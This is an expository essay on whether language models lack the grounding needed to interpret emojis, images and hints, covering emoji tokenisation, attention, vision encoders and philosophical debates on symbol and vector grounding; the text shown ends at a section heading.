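# Whether language models lack the grounding humans use to interpret emojis, images and implied meaning

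## The argument, and how a model receives an emoji or a picture

Large language models are computer programs that produce text by predicting it one piece at a time. People write to them much as they write to each other, with emojis, photographs, jokes and hints. Philosophers, linguists and engineers disagree about whether the programs understand such things. For example, suppose someone asks a colleague to take over a late shift, and the colleague replies "Sure 🙂". The reply may be friendly, or it may be cold, from a person who has said yes too often and wants that noticed. EmojiFYI's *Wajah Agak Tersenyum*, a reference entry on this emoji, lists both mild goodwill on the surface and irony, resignation or passive aggression depending on context.

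The person who asked has plenty to go on. They know how this colleague usually writes, how many favours they have already had, and what it is like to put on a smile without meaning it. Many writers hold that a language model has nothing comparable. Their argument has three premises:

1. A model receives emojis, pictures and hints only as tokens, the units into which software cuts its input, and learns about them only from patterns in its training data.
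2. Such patterns do not supply grounding in things, bodies, feelings and shared situations.
3. Interpreting these cues well requires that grounding.

Grounding ties a symbol to something beyond other symbols, and there are several kinds. Referential grounding ties a symbol to the thing it stands for, and sensorimotor grounding ties it to perception and bodily action. Communicative grounding is how two speakers establish that they understand each other.

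Writers draw two conclusions from the premises. The first, about performance, is that models interpret non-verbal cues and hints less accurately than people do. The second, about understanding, is that models do not understand such cues at all, regardless of how they score.

The argument's conclusion depends on what "well" means in premise 3. If it means "accurately", the conclusion is the claim about performance, which test results can refute. If a model interprets "Sure 🙂" as accurately as people do, then either accuracy does not require grounding or the model got grounding from somewhere. If "well" means "with understanding", the conclusion is the claim about understanding. The same result would not refute that claim, because it does not imply that models will score low.

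Low scores are also weak evidence that a model lacks understanding, because models can fail for unrelated reasons. *When Informal Text Breaks NLI* (2026) tested two older models on judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One of them, ELECTRA, has no emojis in its vocabulary, so its software replaced each emoji with a placeholder for "unknown" before the model received the text, and ELECTRA then made errors. A person who understands emojis would also make errors if the emojis were blacked out.

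Grounding is also distinct from understanding. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that some language models can have internal states with referential grounding, but they decline to say whether any model understands anything. They think grounded states are probably not enough for understanding. Refuting premise 2 would therefore remove one reason to think that models lack understanding, without showing that they have it.

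### The path of 🙂 from code point to vector

A phone sends 🙂 as a number. The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the shared list of the world's characters, gives this one the code point U+1F642 (128,578 in decimal) and the name SLIGHTLY SMILING FACE. Each receiving phone or website draws its own version of the face.

For storage and transmission, the UTF-8 standard turns the number into bytes, which are groups of eight binary digits. A code point this high takes four bytes, which follow a fixed template: 11110xxx 10xxxxxx 10xxxxxx 10xxxxxx. The binary digits of 1F642, padded to 21 places, are 000 011111 011001 000010. Filling the x's with these digits gives 11110000 10011111 10011001 10000010, which programmers write as F0 9F 99 82. The slightly frowning face 🙁 is one code point earlier, at U+1F641, so its bytes are F0 9F 99 81. The smile and the frown differ only by one in the last byte,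 and nothing in the encoding marks either as pleasant, so if a model treats them differently, the difference comes from training.

A program called a tokeniser then cuts the message into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Most developers build that vocabulary by byte-pair encoding. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) explains that the algorithm starts from single characters, merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a body of text, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches its target size. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) gives a typical size of 50,000 to 200,000 entries. Many current tokenisers run the procedure on bytes instead of characters. The resulting vocabulary has single tokens for common words, and the tokeniser splits rare words into several tokens.

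An emoji can be a single token or be split into several. Cook (2025), in *ChatGPT tokens and Unicode*, found that ChatGPT's tokeniser turned the rocket 🚀 into three tokens, numbered 9468, 248 and 222. The rocket has four bytes in UTF-8, so one of the tokens must cover two bytes. Among the characters in the same upper range of Unicode, 3,404 had a token of their own, and the rest took two to four tokens.

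Tokenisers differ more on emojis than on ordinary prose. Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026), in *How Long Is a Piece of String?*, ran samples from a set of about 5,000 emojis through ten tokenisers, including those of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 2.5. The tokeniser that fitted the most characters into a token fitted twice as many as the one that fitted the fewest. For most models, essays and code yielded nearly ten times as many characters per token as emojis. Emojis with a skin tone take even more tokens, because they combine a base character with a modifier and sometimes with further characters. Li, Meka and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Skin, Digital Bias*, counted tokens for 2,735 of them in small open models from 2024. The average was about 4 tokens per emoji for Gemma 2 and about 10 for Llama 3.2. Mistral's tokeniser used two tokens for each of the four lighter skin tones and five for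 the darkest, which illustrates how little the way a tokeniser splits text has to do with meaning.

The bytes F0 9F 99 82 identify 🙂 exactly, whether a model receives them as one token or four. RoBERTa, a 2019 model and the second one tested in *When Informal Text Breaks NLI*, has a tokeniser that covers every possible byte, so it never falls back on the "unknown" placeholder. Its accuracy still fell by 8 percentage points on text with emojis. The paper attributes this drop to fragments that carry no semantic signal, but that explanation goes further than the result supports. RoBERTa received all the information that ELECTRA's tokeniser discarded, but failed to use it.

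Current models are trained on many such fragments. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, studied the tokeniser of Qwen3.8, a recent Chinese model, which splits a character into its raw bytes only when the vocabulary has no token for it. In WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots, emojis caused a quarter of these splits. Bytes from all the splits made up only about one token in 1,100, but training sets are very large. At the 36 trillion training tokens reported for the earlier Qwen3, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the typical byte of this kind occurred about 700 million times. They checked the estimate against the weights of four open models and found that training had changed the entry for every byte value except the thirteen that can never occur in valid text.

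This shows that the models have practice with the individual bytes, but not necessarily with the emoji they form. The bytes 9F, 99 and 82 also occur in Korean syllables and rare Chinese characters, so none of them can represent a smile on its own. A model has to combine them later in its processing.

The model next converts each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, using a table that holds one vector for every token in its vocabulary. In the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.8, each vector has 5,120 numbers. The numbers start out random, and training adjusts them until tokens that occur in similar surroundings have similar vectors. Researchers usually measure the similarity of two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

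So far 🙂 would get the same numbers in a love letter and in a resignation letter. Attention changes that. At each layer of the network the model computes three further vectors for every token, called its query, key and value. It compares the query of one token with the keys of the tokens available to it, converts the results into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to mix the values. In the usual notation,

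Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and softmax is the function that converts scores into weights. If three tokens had scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the first would contribute most of the mixture. The model adds the mixture to the token's vector, processes the sum further, and does the same again in the next layer, over dozens of layers in a large model.

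Van Duijn and colleagues illustrate this with the word "bank", whose vector after these steps differs between a sentence about withdrawing money and one about a swimmer on a river. The vector at 🙂 likewise depends on the earlier messages, such as three requests for favours and two curt answers. In most chat models, a token draws only on what came before it, so a later "just kidding" doesn't change the vector at 🙂. Only the vectors of the later words can reflect the correction.

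There is some evidence that models combine the pieces of an emoji as they process it. Li and colleagues took the vector that a model had computed by the end of an emoji and measured its cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) from the vector for the emoji's description in words. For emojis without a skin tone, the distance was 0.82 in the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 and 0.61 in the 9-billion version. Llama models showed the same trend more weakly. These models are small by the standards of 2026, and closeness to a description does not show a grasp of irony, but the result does not fit the view that the pieces stay separate.

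### Emoticons and pictures

An emoticon such as :-) has no code point of its own. It consists of a colon, a hyphen and a closing bracket, which are mostly used as punctuation or in computer code. A tokeniser may have a merged token for a very common emoticon, but it splits the thousands of rarer ones into the same tokens it uses for lists and programs, so a model can recognise them as faces only from context. *False Friends in the Shell* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who ends a request to delete a folder with a tilde (~) to sound relaxed. The same character is the standard Unix shorthand for the user's home directory.

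The software handles a picture differently, cutting it into small squares called patches and turning each patch into one vector. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) uses pictures of 224 by 224 pixels and patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives 16 rows of 16 patches, or 256 vision tokens. Each pixel has three colour values, so a patch contains 588 numbers, which a single matrix multiplication can map to a vector of the length the model uses. Doubling the picture's width and height gives 1,024 tokens, which helps with small print and charts.

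In most vision-language models, which are trained on pictures as well as text, the patch vectors first go through a vision encoder, a separate network in which patches exchange information by attention. The vector for a patch showing the corner of a mouth can then include information about the eyes. The encoder's output joins the text tokens in the main network. Developers usually train the encoder beforehand on another task, often matching pictures with their captions. But Kimi K3, a Chinese model, has an encoder trained from scratch together with the language model, and the newest version of Google's Gemma has no encoder and feeds patches straight into the main network.

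Brown and colleagues compared these designs by training small models of each type on the same data with the same total computation. Encoders trained from scratch did as well on questions about pictures as encoders trained beforehand. Models without an encoder did worse, especially on printed text and charts, and adding as many parameters to the main network as an encoder has did not close the gap. The largest models in the study had 6.4 billion parameters in the main network, far fewer than the leading systems. The results bear on premise 1 because they show that a network does better with parts that handle only vision, and so does not process pictures simply as more text.

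A text token is an entry in a finite list, and its number is unrelated to its meaning. Developers of vision-language models also call image patches tokens, but there is no list of permitted patches. The model calculates each patch's vector from its pixel values, so if the person in a photograph smiles a little more, the numbers change a little. The same emoji can reach a model in either form. When someone types 🙂 into a chat, the model receives a code with an arbitrary relation to faces, but if they send a screenshot of that chat, it receives a drawing of a face.

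### What training adds

Both kinds of vector become useful through training, and the longest stage of training is pretraining. The model receives a passage from its training data and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. A probability of 0.1 gives a penalty of 2.30, and a probability of 0.2 gives 1.61. The program adjusts all the model's parameters slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, then repeats the process.

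This procedure is how a model learns the patterns in training data that Premise 1 refers to, and those patterns can be subtle. Suppose the data contain many exchanges in which someone writes "Sure 🙂". In some, the other person answers "you're the best!", and in others, "ok, what did I do". Parameters that distinguish the two situations using the earlier text will predict the answers better and incur lower penalties. Pretraining therefore favours any internal distinction that helps predict how people react to a smiling emoji, whether or not that distinction resembles anything in a human reader.

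Pictures usually enter the same procedure but are treated differently from text. *More Than Seeing* (2026) describes a common method that places patch vectors among the text tokens in one long sequence and penalizes the model only for errors in predicting the text. A model trained this way never has to predict the rest of a face from half of it, so it learns about faces to the extent that they help it predict words.

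After pretraining, developers train the model on examples of good answers and then on human feedback. In the standard version of the feedback stage, people compare replies to the same message, a second model learns to predict which reply they will prefer, and reinforcement learning adjusts the first model towards replies that the second one scores highly. Reinforcement learning means learning from rewards for one's own actions rather than by copying correct answers. This stage fits premise 1 less well than pretraining does. When a rater marks down a cheerful answer to a chilly "Sure 🙂", the model gets feedback on its own reply from a person who interpreted the smile. The model still receives only a number, but Coelho Mollo and Millière rely heavily on this stage to argue that a model's vectors can refer to things.

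### How much premise 1 settles

The first half of premise 1, that models receive such cues only as tokens, is true if patches count as tokens, but it proves very little. When a person looks at 🙂 on a screen, the retina converts the light into electrical pulses, and the brain receives only this code. If receiving only a code ruled out understanding, people couldn't understand the emoji either.

A defender of the argument can fairly reply that a child's nerve signals came together with a parent's face, a warm arm and the chance to smile back, while a text-trained model's tokens came together with other tokens. This difference is real, but it concerns what each code has been connected with, which is the subject of premise 2. Phrases such as "it only processes tokens" sound like complete arguments, but they depend on a second claim that the speaker has yet to defend.

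The other half of the premise, that models learn about such cues only from patterns in training data, is also vague. "Training data" can mean anything that ever changed the system, and in that sense people also learn only from training data. The premise is definite only if the data are text, as they were for the models that provoked much of this debate, such as GPT-3. That claim is false for the leading models of 2026. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under European law, lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. According to *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026), models such as Kimi K3, GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash take in visual data while the base model is still in training, rather than after it has learned language from text. The system in *Youtu-Parsing-Omni*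 (2026) also takes in sound, passing pictures, video and audio through one shared encoder before they reach the language model.

The totals somewhat overstate what the models receive. OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra produces only text, and that its audio and video data consist in part of transcripts, captions and similar descriptions. A transcript of "sure" omits the tone of voice that would have let a listener tell whether the speaker minded. Billions of images do give a model information that text does not contain. Experiments are needed to determine how much of a face or gesture it retains beyond what helps predict the surrounding words, because counts of images or hours don't measure this.

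## Whether symbols learned from text can be about anything

According to premise 2, patterns in training data don't supply grounding. Philosophers have argued most about referential grounding, the link between a symbol and the thing it is about. The word "peach" is about peaches, and so is 🍑 in a shopping list. If text alone can't create that link, then a text-trained model's vectors for "peach" and 🍑 are not about fruit or anything else, and premise 2 is true at least of referential grounding. Most of the support for the view that text alone can't create the link comes from two thought experiments.

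### The dictionary and the octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined an attempt to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Coelho Mollo and Millière retell the example with a learner that knows no language at all. The reasoning has five steps:

1. The learner has only the symbols in the dictionary, and their shapes give no clue to what they stand for.
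2. The dictionary explains each symbol with other symbols.
3. Looking up definitions therefore leads only to more symbols, and eventually back to ones the learner has already looked up.
4. To find out what the symbols stand for, the learner needs a tie between at least some of them and something that is not a symbol.
5. So the learner can't find out from the dictionary alone what its symbols stand for.

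Harnad called this difficulty the symbol grounding problem. The problem is to explain how symbols could have meaning for the system that uses them, and not only for the people who read its output. He was criticizing the AI of the time, which manipulated symbols by explicit rules.

The fourth step requires only some symbols to be tied to the world. Suppose a dictionary has three entries: "large: not small", "small: not large" and "huge: very large". A reader who knows only "not" and "very" would be led from one unknown word to another, but could work out "large" and "huge" after learning "small" by handling small things. Harnad (2023), in *Vector Grounding?*, reports that about 1,000 words learned in some direct way like this would be enough to define all the others in a dictionary. In his view, a model trained only on text lacks those directly learned words, and more text won't provide them.

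The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published the other thought experiment in 2020. Two English speakers, stranded on neighbouring islands, send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A brilliant octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. The argument from this story goes:

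1. The octopus has received only signals, in a certain order.
2. Meaning is a relation between signals and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate.
3. The order of the signals does not reveal that relation.
4. So the octopus has not learned what the signals mean, however good its replies are.
5. A model trained only on text is in the same position as the octopus.
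6. So the model has not learned what words mean.

Bender and Koller also expected the octopus to be found out. If a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult, its answer would be useless because it has never dealt with coconuts. Coelho Mollo and Millière drop this part of the story, since language models often answer such questions plausibly. In their version, the castaways may never notice the switch. Bender and Koller were thus making a claim about performance as well as one about understanding. Language models have since undermined the claim about performance, but the claim about understanding still stands if the argument's third step is correct. The fifth step no longer describes the leading models of 2026, which also learn from pictures.

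Language models compute with vectors rather than the symbols Harnad had in mind. These vectors are less arbitrary than the shapes of words, since training places the vector for 🍑 near the one for "peach". But a vector's neighbours are only more vectors, so explaining its meaning through them still seems circular. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the vector grounding problem. Harnad doesn't consider it a new problem, because he counts vector algebra as another way of manipulating symbols by their shape.

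### Five kinds of grounding

People who say that a model "lacks grounding" may mean quite different things. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five meanings, and emojis can illustrate each.

| Kind | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the thing it stands for | 🍑 in "we need 🍑 and bread", and actual peaches |
| Sensorimotor | A representation and a sensory or motor representation in the same system | 🍋 and a memory of sourness |
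| Relational | A representation and other representations in the language | 🎂 and the words "birthday" and "candles" |
| Communicative | Two speakers' interpretations of the same exchange | Someone answers 🙃 with "joking?" and the sender confirms it |
| Epistemic | A representation and a store of knowledge | A chatbot looks up 🦤 in a database and finds that it shows a dodo |

They argue that only referential grounding solves Harnad's problem. Linking 🍋 to an inner image of sourness connects one representation to another, and something still has to connect that image to lemons. Two people who agree on what 🙃 means are using representations that already have content, and so is the person who writes a database entry on the dodo. Relational grounding may be enough for "and", which doesn't stand for a thing and whose meaning could consist entirely of the inferences it allows.

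Harnad would object to Coelho Mollo and Millière's treatment of sensorimotor grounding. He uses the term to mean the capacity to recognise and do things with real apples, not just images of them. According to Rhee's *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), their published paper also allows for this sense, in which sensors are in direct contact with the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière still deny that reference requires such contact, so their disagreement with Harnad is about more than terminology.

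Premise 2 mentions feelings, but none of the five listed kinds of grounding covers them, so a system could have all five without ever having had an emotion. This omission matters a good deal for 🙂 but little for 🍑.

### Relations among concepts, and words with a history

In reply to the dictionary argument, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) accept that a text-trained model has only relations among its representations, but they deny that this is a defect, because they hold that meaning comes largely from a concept's role among other concepts. For example, someone who learns that a melon is larger than a peach and a peach is larger than a cherry can infer that the melon is larger than the cherry, and that the cherry is the smallest of the three. A person who reliably draws inferences like these knows most of what there is to know about "larger", and a model can learn from text to draw them.

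Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, answer that human concepts have their roles only because people perceive, act and hold each other to account for what they say. On their view, a model that copies the pattern of those roles has a shadow of meaning. This answer mostly restates the disagreement, because Piantadosi and Hill could reply that the pattern is the meaning, wherever it came from.

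A more serious difficulty is that one pattern of relations can fit two different sets of things. A mirror image of this world, in which most people write with the other hand and the heart lies on the other side of the chest, could contain exactly the same texts. Relations among the words therefore can't determine which hand "left" refers to. Conceptual role may account for much of meaning, but reference depends partly on how a word connects with the world outside the text.

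Exact ties of this sort may be rare. *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics* (Eichholtz, 2023) explains the philosopher Anders Søgaard's proposal to match words with objects using the geometry of vectors. In a language model, the vector for "peach" might lie close to the one for "apricot" and far from the one for "hammer". If a vision model's vectors for pictures of these objects lie at matching distances, a program can line up the two spaces and pair each word with an object. Experiments have found language and vision models whose spaces match in this way. By the standard of Coelho Mollo and Millière, however, the pairing connects vectors with other vectors, and the vectors for pictures still need a connection with actual peaches.

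Mandelkern and Linzen's *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024) starts from the fact that people can refer to Napoleon without having met him. According to a theory that goes back to Saul Kripke, they can do so because they got the name from others, in a chain that reaches back to people who knew him. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that the texts used to train a model belong to such chains. Its input consists of words that a community already uses to refer to things, and its output continues that use. By contrast, if ants crawling over sand happened to trace the word "Napoleon", the word would refer to nobody, because no chain would connect their tracks with the emperor. Koch (2025) defends a similar view for names and some other terms.

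If this is right, the octopus argument fails at its third step, at least for reference. The octopus uses the castaways' word "coconut", which already refers to coconuts, so it doesn't need to work out from the signals what the word refers to.

But inheriting reference requires very little. A photocopier can produce a page on which "Napoleon" refers to Napoleon. A model inherits from its community both uses of 🍑, for the fruit and for buttocks, whether or not it can tell which one a message calls for. Rhee similarly objects that a chain of uses explains why a word is connected with its referent, but not how anything inside the model selects the right associations in context.

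### A causal link and a history of selection

Coelho Mollo and Millière look for reference in a model's internal states. Copies of their 2023 preprint still circulate, and its abstract singles out models trained with human feedback. The version published in February 2026 states a more general thesis, that language models can have states about the world even without pictures or a body. It requires two things of such a state:

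1. The state stands in a suitable causal-informational relation to something in the world.
2. A history of selection has given the state the function of carrying that information.

The conditions come from teleosemantics, a family of theories that philosophers developed for animals. On these theories, a state represents whatever it has the function of carrying information about. Carrying information is not enough to make something a representation, since every effect carries information about its cause, as smoke does about fire. A representation must also be capable of being wrong, which smoke is not.

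Selection is supposed to explain how error is possible. A heart's function is to pump blood because past hearts helped their owners survive by pumping it, so a heart that stops pumping is malfunctioning. In the same way, evolution kept certain cells in the visual cortex because they responded to edges. The Kanizsa triangle is a drawing in which people see edges that aren't there, and when those cells respond to these edges, they misrepresent what is on the page.

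For text-trained models, the causal condition is the easier one to meet. People who grow, buy and eat peaches write about them, so peaches leave traces in text. Even the order of words often follows the order of events, as in Caesar's "Veni, vidi, vici". The model's link to peaches is indirect, but most people also have only an indirect link to enriched uranium, and they can still think about it. In a summary of their published paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that a model depends completely on such indirect links, which no animal does.

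The main argument for the selection condition is based on training after pretraining. Suppose raters compare two answers to a question about where 🍑 grow, "on trees" and "underground", and prefer the true one. Training then makes such true answers more likely and keeps the internal states that help produce them. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, it keeps these states because they carry information about peaches, which gives them the function of carrying it. The model may still make mistakes, but in those cases a state would be failing at its function, as with the cells and the Kanizsa triangle.

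The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod (2024) finds it odd that whether a language model has content should depend on a relatively marginal stage of training, which isn't what makes these models so impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a system is doesn't settle whether it has content, since many simple animals have states that represent things and a very capable system might have none.

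They also argue, more tentatively, that pretraining can be enough in some domains. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a model can often predict text more efficiently by keeping track of the situation than by memorising sentences. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained only to predict moves in records of the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Nanda and colleagues (2023) found directions in its internal states that marked each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they altered those states to change a square from "yours" to "mine", the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

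This experiment shows that the states affect the model's output, which a correlation alone would not show. But Othello is a favourable case, as Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge, because its rules are fixed. The list of moves also completely determines the position on the board, whereas no list of sentences determines whether the peaches in a particular kitchen are ripe or whether a colleague minds taking another shift.

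The experiment also leaves the selection condition open. In *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, Quigley and Maynard (2026) distinguish whether a mechanism contributes to success now from whether training retained it for that contribution. They audited a small agent in a grid world and a set of pretrained word vectors, and in both they found evidence that the mechanism contributed but could not certify why training had retained it. Switching a mechanism off today can't settle that, because the selection condition concerns the past. Settling it would require historical controls, such as training runs in which the rewards no longer depended on truth. Without them, the case that a large chatbot's states were selected for information about peaches is plausible but rests mainly on a description of how developers train chatbots.

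Coelho Mollo and Millière are stricter about some models that process pictures, such as CLIP, which is trained to match images with their captions. They consider CLIP a poor candidate for referential grounding because its training rewards only correct matches. This is hard to reconcile with their view of Othello-GPT, whose training rewarded only correct predictions of the next move. If tracking the board counts toward grounding because it helps Othello-GPT predict moves, then tracking peaches should count when it helps CLIP match a photograph of peaches with the right caption.

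The history requirement also matters for premise 3, which holds that interpreting cues well requires grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a "Swamp LLM", an untrained model whose random starting values happen to match those of a fully trained one. They hold that its states would refer to nothing, because nothing in its past selected them. Yet it would give the same answers as the trained model. If they are right about reference, interpreting cues accurately does not require referential grounding, and a model's lack of such grounding is no reason to expect low test scores.

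### What a model borrows from people

Harnad and Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that a text-trained model's only links with the world pass through people, but they disagree about whether such links can be enough. Harnad accepts that words can get their meaning indirectly, through other words. People blind from birth know a lot about colour from what others tell them. He argues that they can make sense of it because they have grounded enough other words in their own experience, through touch and hearing, for example. Likewise, a person who has never seen uranium can understand a description of it because they have lifted heavy things and handled metal. A text-trained model has grounded no words in experience, so for Harnad its words are still defined only by other words.

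The uranium comparison therefore leaves out something important about people. But Harnad is also asking what words mean *to* the model, and whether it could recognise and handle the things they stand for, whereas Coelho Mollo and Millière ask only whether the model's states are *about* those things. A text-trained model could meet their standard without meeting his.

Harnad allows that a robot might pass his test if it could recognise and manipulate things on its own, over a lifetime, as well as people do. Coelho Mollo and Millière also single out robots, such as those running Google's Gemini Robotics models. Developers train these models on a combination of images, language and records of movement, and training preserves some internal states because they help the robot act successfully. No current robot is close to meeting Harnad's standard, but these systems have the kind of link to the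 world that he said a text-trained model could never get.

Floridi and colleagues set a higher bar. They describe a person with a question as being in a situation *h*. P_human(*h*) is the set of statements that an ideally careful person could draw from reliable texts, and P_AI(*h*) is the set that a reader takes from the model's answer. The answer is sound if every statement in it belongs to the human set:

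P_AI(*h*) ⊆ P_human(*h*)

Floridi and colleagues conclude that language models get around the symbol grounding problem rather than solve it, by using texts that people have already grounded. In their diagram, an arrow for experience runs from people to the world, but the model has no such arrow. The model can still give sound answers, which contain nothing false but may be incomplete. For example, "light and carbon dioxide" is a sound answer to what photosynthesis needs, even though it leaves out water, but adding "soil" would make it unsound.

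The notation makes their position clear but doesn't prove it, because they chose to draw the diagram without an arrow from the model to the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière could draw an arrow that runs from peaches, through the people who write about them, to the model. The disagreement would then be about whether this indirect route counts as a connection to the world.

Floridi and colleagues apply the same reasoning to pictures, since people take photographs and cameras turn them into data. They discuss an experiment by Wu and colleagues (2025), who measured the probability a model gave to a word. Matching cues from a scene or caption raised that probability by more than the word's usual co-occurrence with those cues would explain. Certain attention heads in the middle layers gathered this information, and disabling some of them removed part of the effect. Floridi and colleagues still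 consider this a pattern between two sets of representations. They say much the same of current robots, which they argue process sensor data without experiencing anything. Their objection has now moved from reference to experience, which a theory of reference can't be expected to supply.

Cojocariu (2026) raises a more specific objection in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, arguing that grounding belongs to organisms before it belongs to words. A cat stalking a mouse is connected to the mouse through its senses, movements and hunger, without language. A child has a similar connection to cats before she learns the word "cat", and the word then attaches to that connection. Models start instead with the public use of words.

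Cojocariu also doubts that teleosemantics transfers from animals to models. The theory's standard example is a frog that snaps at flies. If the frog's detector responds to shadows or pellets instead, the frog goes hungry, so selection depends on actual flies. Cojocariu argues that human raters do the selecting when developers train a chatbot, and that the chatbot gets its connection with the world from them.

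This objection is strong. If raters share a false belief about peaches, training will reward the false answer, and the states that survive will be the ones that track what raters approve of. Where raters check the facts, they approve answers because the answers are true, and Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument works better. So whether a state is about peaches or about raters' opinions of peaches may depend on how carefully people rated answers on that topic. The objection doesn't apply to a robot trained with a reward for picking up a cup, because the reward depends on the cup leaving the table.

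Cojocariu concludes that no test conducted in language could distinguish real grounding from a very good command of language. If so, low scores don't support the claim about understanding either, and its defenders need other arguments for it.

### Whether a model means anything by what it writes

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that what words mean depends on the speaker's intentions. Suppose Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window. Whether she means an animal or a piece of sports equipment depends on which she has in mind. If she believes it is the animal, and everyone else can see a cricket bat, most people would say that her statement was false rather than reinterpret her words to make them true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to pronouns, to words such as "tall", and then to every expression, because any string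 of sounds or letters could have meant something else. They conclude that language models' outputs mean nothing, because outputs have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and language models can't plausibly have those intentions.

An emoji is at least as ambiguous as "bat". When a friend writes "bring 🍑", the friend's intention determines whether this is a request for fruit. On this view, nothing determines that when a model produces the same message. Speakers can sometimes borrow an intention, as when Sita passes on a remark about a bat without knowing which kind the first speaker meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think such cases are rare, and a model that composes a new sentence usually has no single earlier speaker to borrow from.

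The premise that models lack the necessary intentions is the weaker one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye support it partly by saying that models learn only from text and so have no information about the things words refer to. But the leading models no longer learn only from text, and Coelho Mollo and Millière dispute the claim about information. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also appeal to how models process information, and that point could hold even for models that receive pictures.

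Even if the conclusion is correct, it is about what models write, while the argument examined here is mostly about cues that people send, and people do have intentions. If "Sure 🙂" means something when a colleague sends it, a model could interpret it accurately and then reply in words that, strictly speaking, mean nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves accept that people can gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from a model's outputs.

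Rhee, a physicist, thinks the debate oversimplifies reference by treating it as a link between one word and one thing. Nobody can inspect that link in another person. People judge that someone is referring to Paris because that person can tell Paris in France from Paris in Texas, accept corrections and carry on the conversation. Rhee therefore proposes that reference consists in a profile, a structured set that includes descriptions, memories, perceptions, inferences, feelings and social uses. A model lacks memories, perceptions and feelings of this kind, but it may still acquire a derivative profile, because people's dealings with the world shape their language and training turns the resulting relations into numbers.

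As evidence, Rhee cites work that found features inside models for particular entities, and directions in their internal states related to emotions. Rhee says these findings do not show human reference or understanding. An advantage of the proposal is that it allows degrees, so a model can have some parts of the profile for 🍑 and lack others. But whether a model refers becomes harder to answer with a yes or no, because Rhee gives no rule for how much of a profile is enough.

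### Peaches and smiles

These theories suit 🍑 fairly well. In "we need 🍑 and bread" it acts as a noun and refers to a kind of fruit, so a friend who comes home with plums has got it wrong. In a flirtatious message it still refers to something, though not to fruit.

🙂 works differently from 🍑. In "Sure 🙂", it can draw attention to an attitude without describing one. Someone who answered "that's not true" would be denying that the sender was willing to take the shift. If 🙂 referred to friendliness, or stated that the sender felt friendly, that answer could also deny the friendliness. The smile is closer to a tone of voice, or to "ouch", which may be insincere but can't be false. So a complete theory of what 🍑 refers to would explain very little about what 🙂 does in that message.

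Interpreting the smile does involve reference. Someone who reads "Sure 🙂" as cold represents the sender as annoyed, and annoyance is part of the world, just as fruit is. A model's internal state could therefore be about the sender's annoyance even though 🙂 refers to nothing. Coelho Mollo and Millière's two conditions can apply to that state. Annoyed people write differently from contented ones, which provides the causal link, and a rater who marks down a cheerful reply to a chilly message contributes to the selection.

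Raters are less reliable here than they were for peaches, because they can look up where peaches grow but usually can't ask whether the sender was annoyed. They guess from the message, as the model does. Training may therefore select states that track how a typical reader interprets a smile, and that reader may be wrong about the sender. This may be good enough for choosing a tactful reply, because the next person to read the exchange will probably react much as the raters did. It is less useful for working out what a particular colleague feels, which can depend on common ground that no rater shares.

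Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that the states match neither description and instead have "alien" contents, which divide up the world by what helps with prediction or reward, not by human concepts. For example, a model might have a single state for messages that tend to precede an apology, covering some resentful smiles, some jokes and some bad news.

Referential grounding is easy to achieve on such theories. Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on the summary by Coelho Mollo and Millière, observed that engineers also tune the internal states of an ordinary automatic controller to guide successful behaviour. A device that holds an oven at 180 degrees might then have a state that is about temperature. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept this because they distinguish having such states from understanding. A model could then represent a colleague's annoyance much as the controller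 represents temperature.

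## What text conveys about the senses and the body

When a friend sends 🍋, a reader who has bitten into a lemon can recall the taste. A language model has never tasted anything, and according to premise 2, patterns in its training data can't make up for that. Experiments can show how much text conveys about how things look, taste and feel, though they can't show directly whether a model has sensorimotor grounding.

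### Grounded cognition and people born blind

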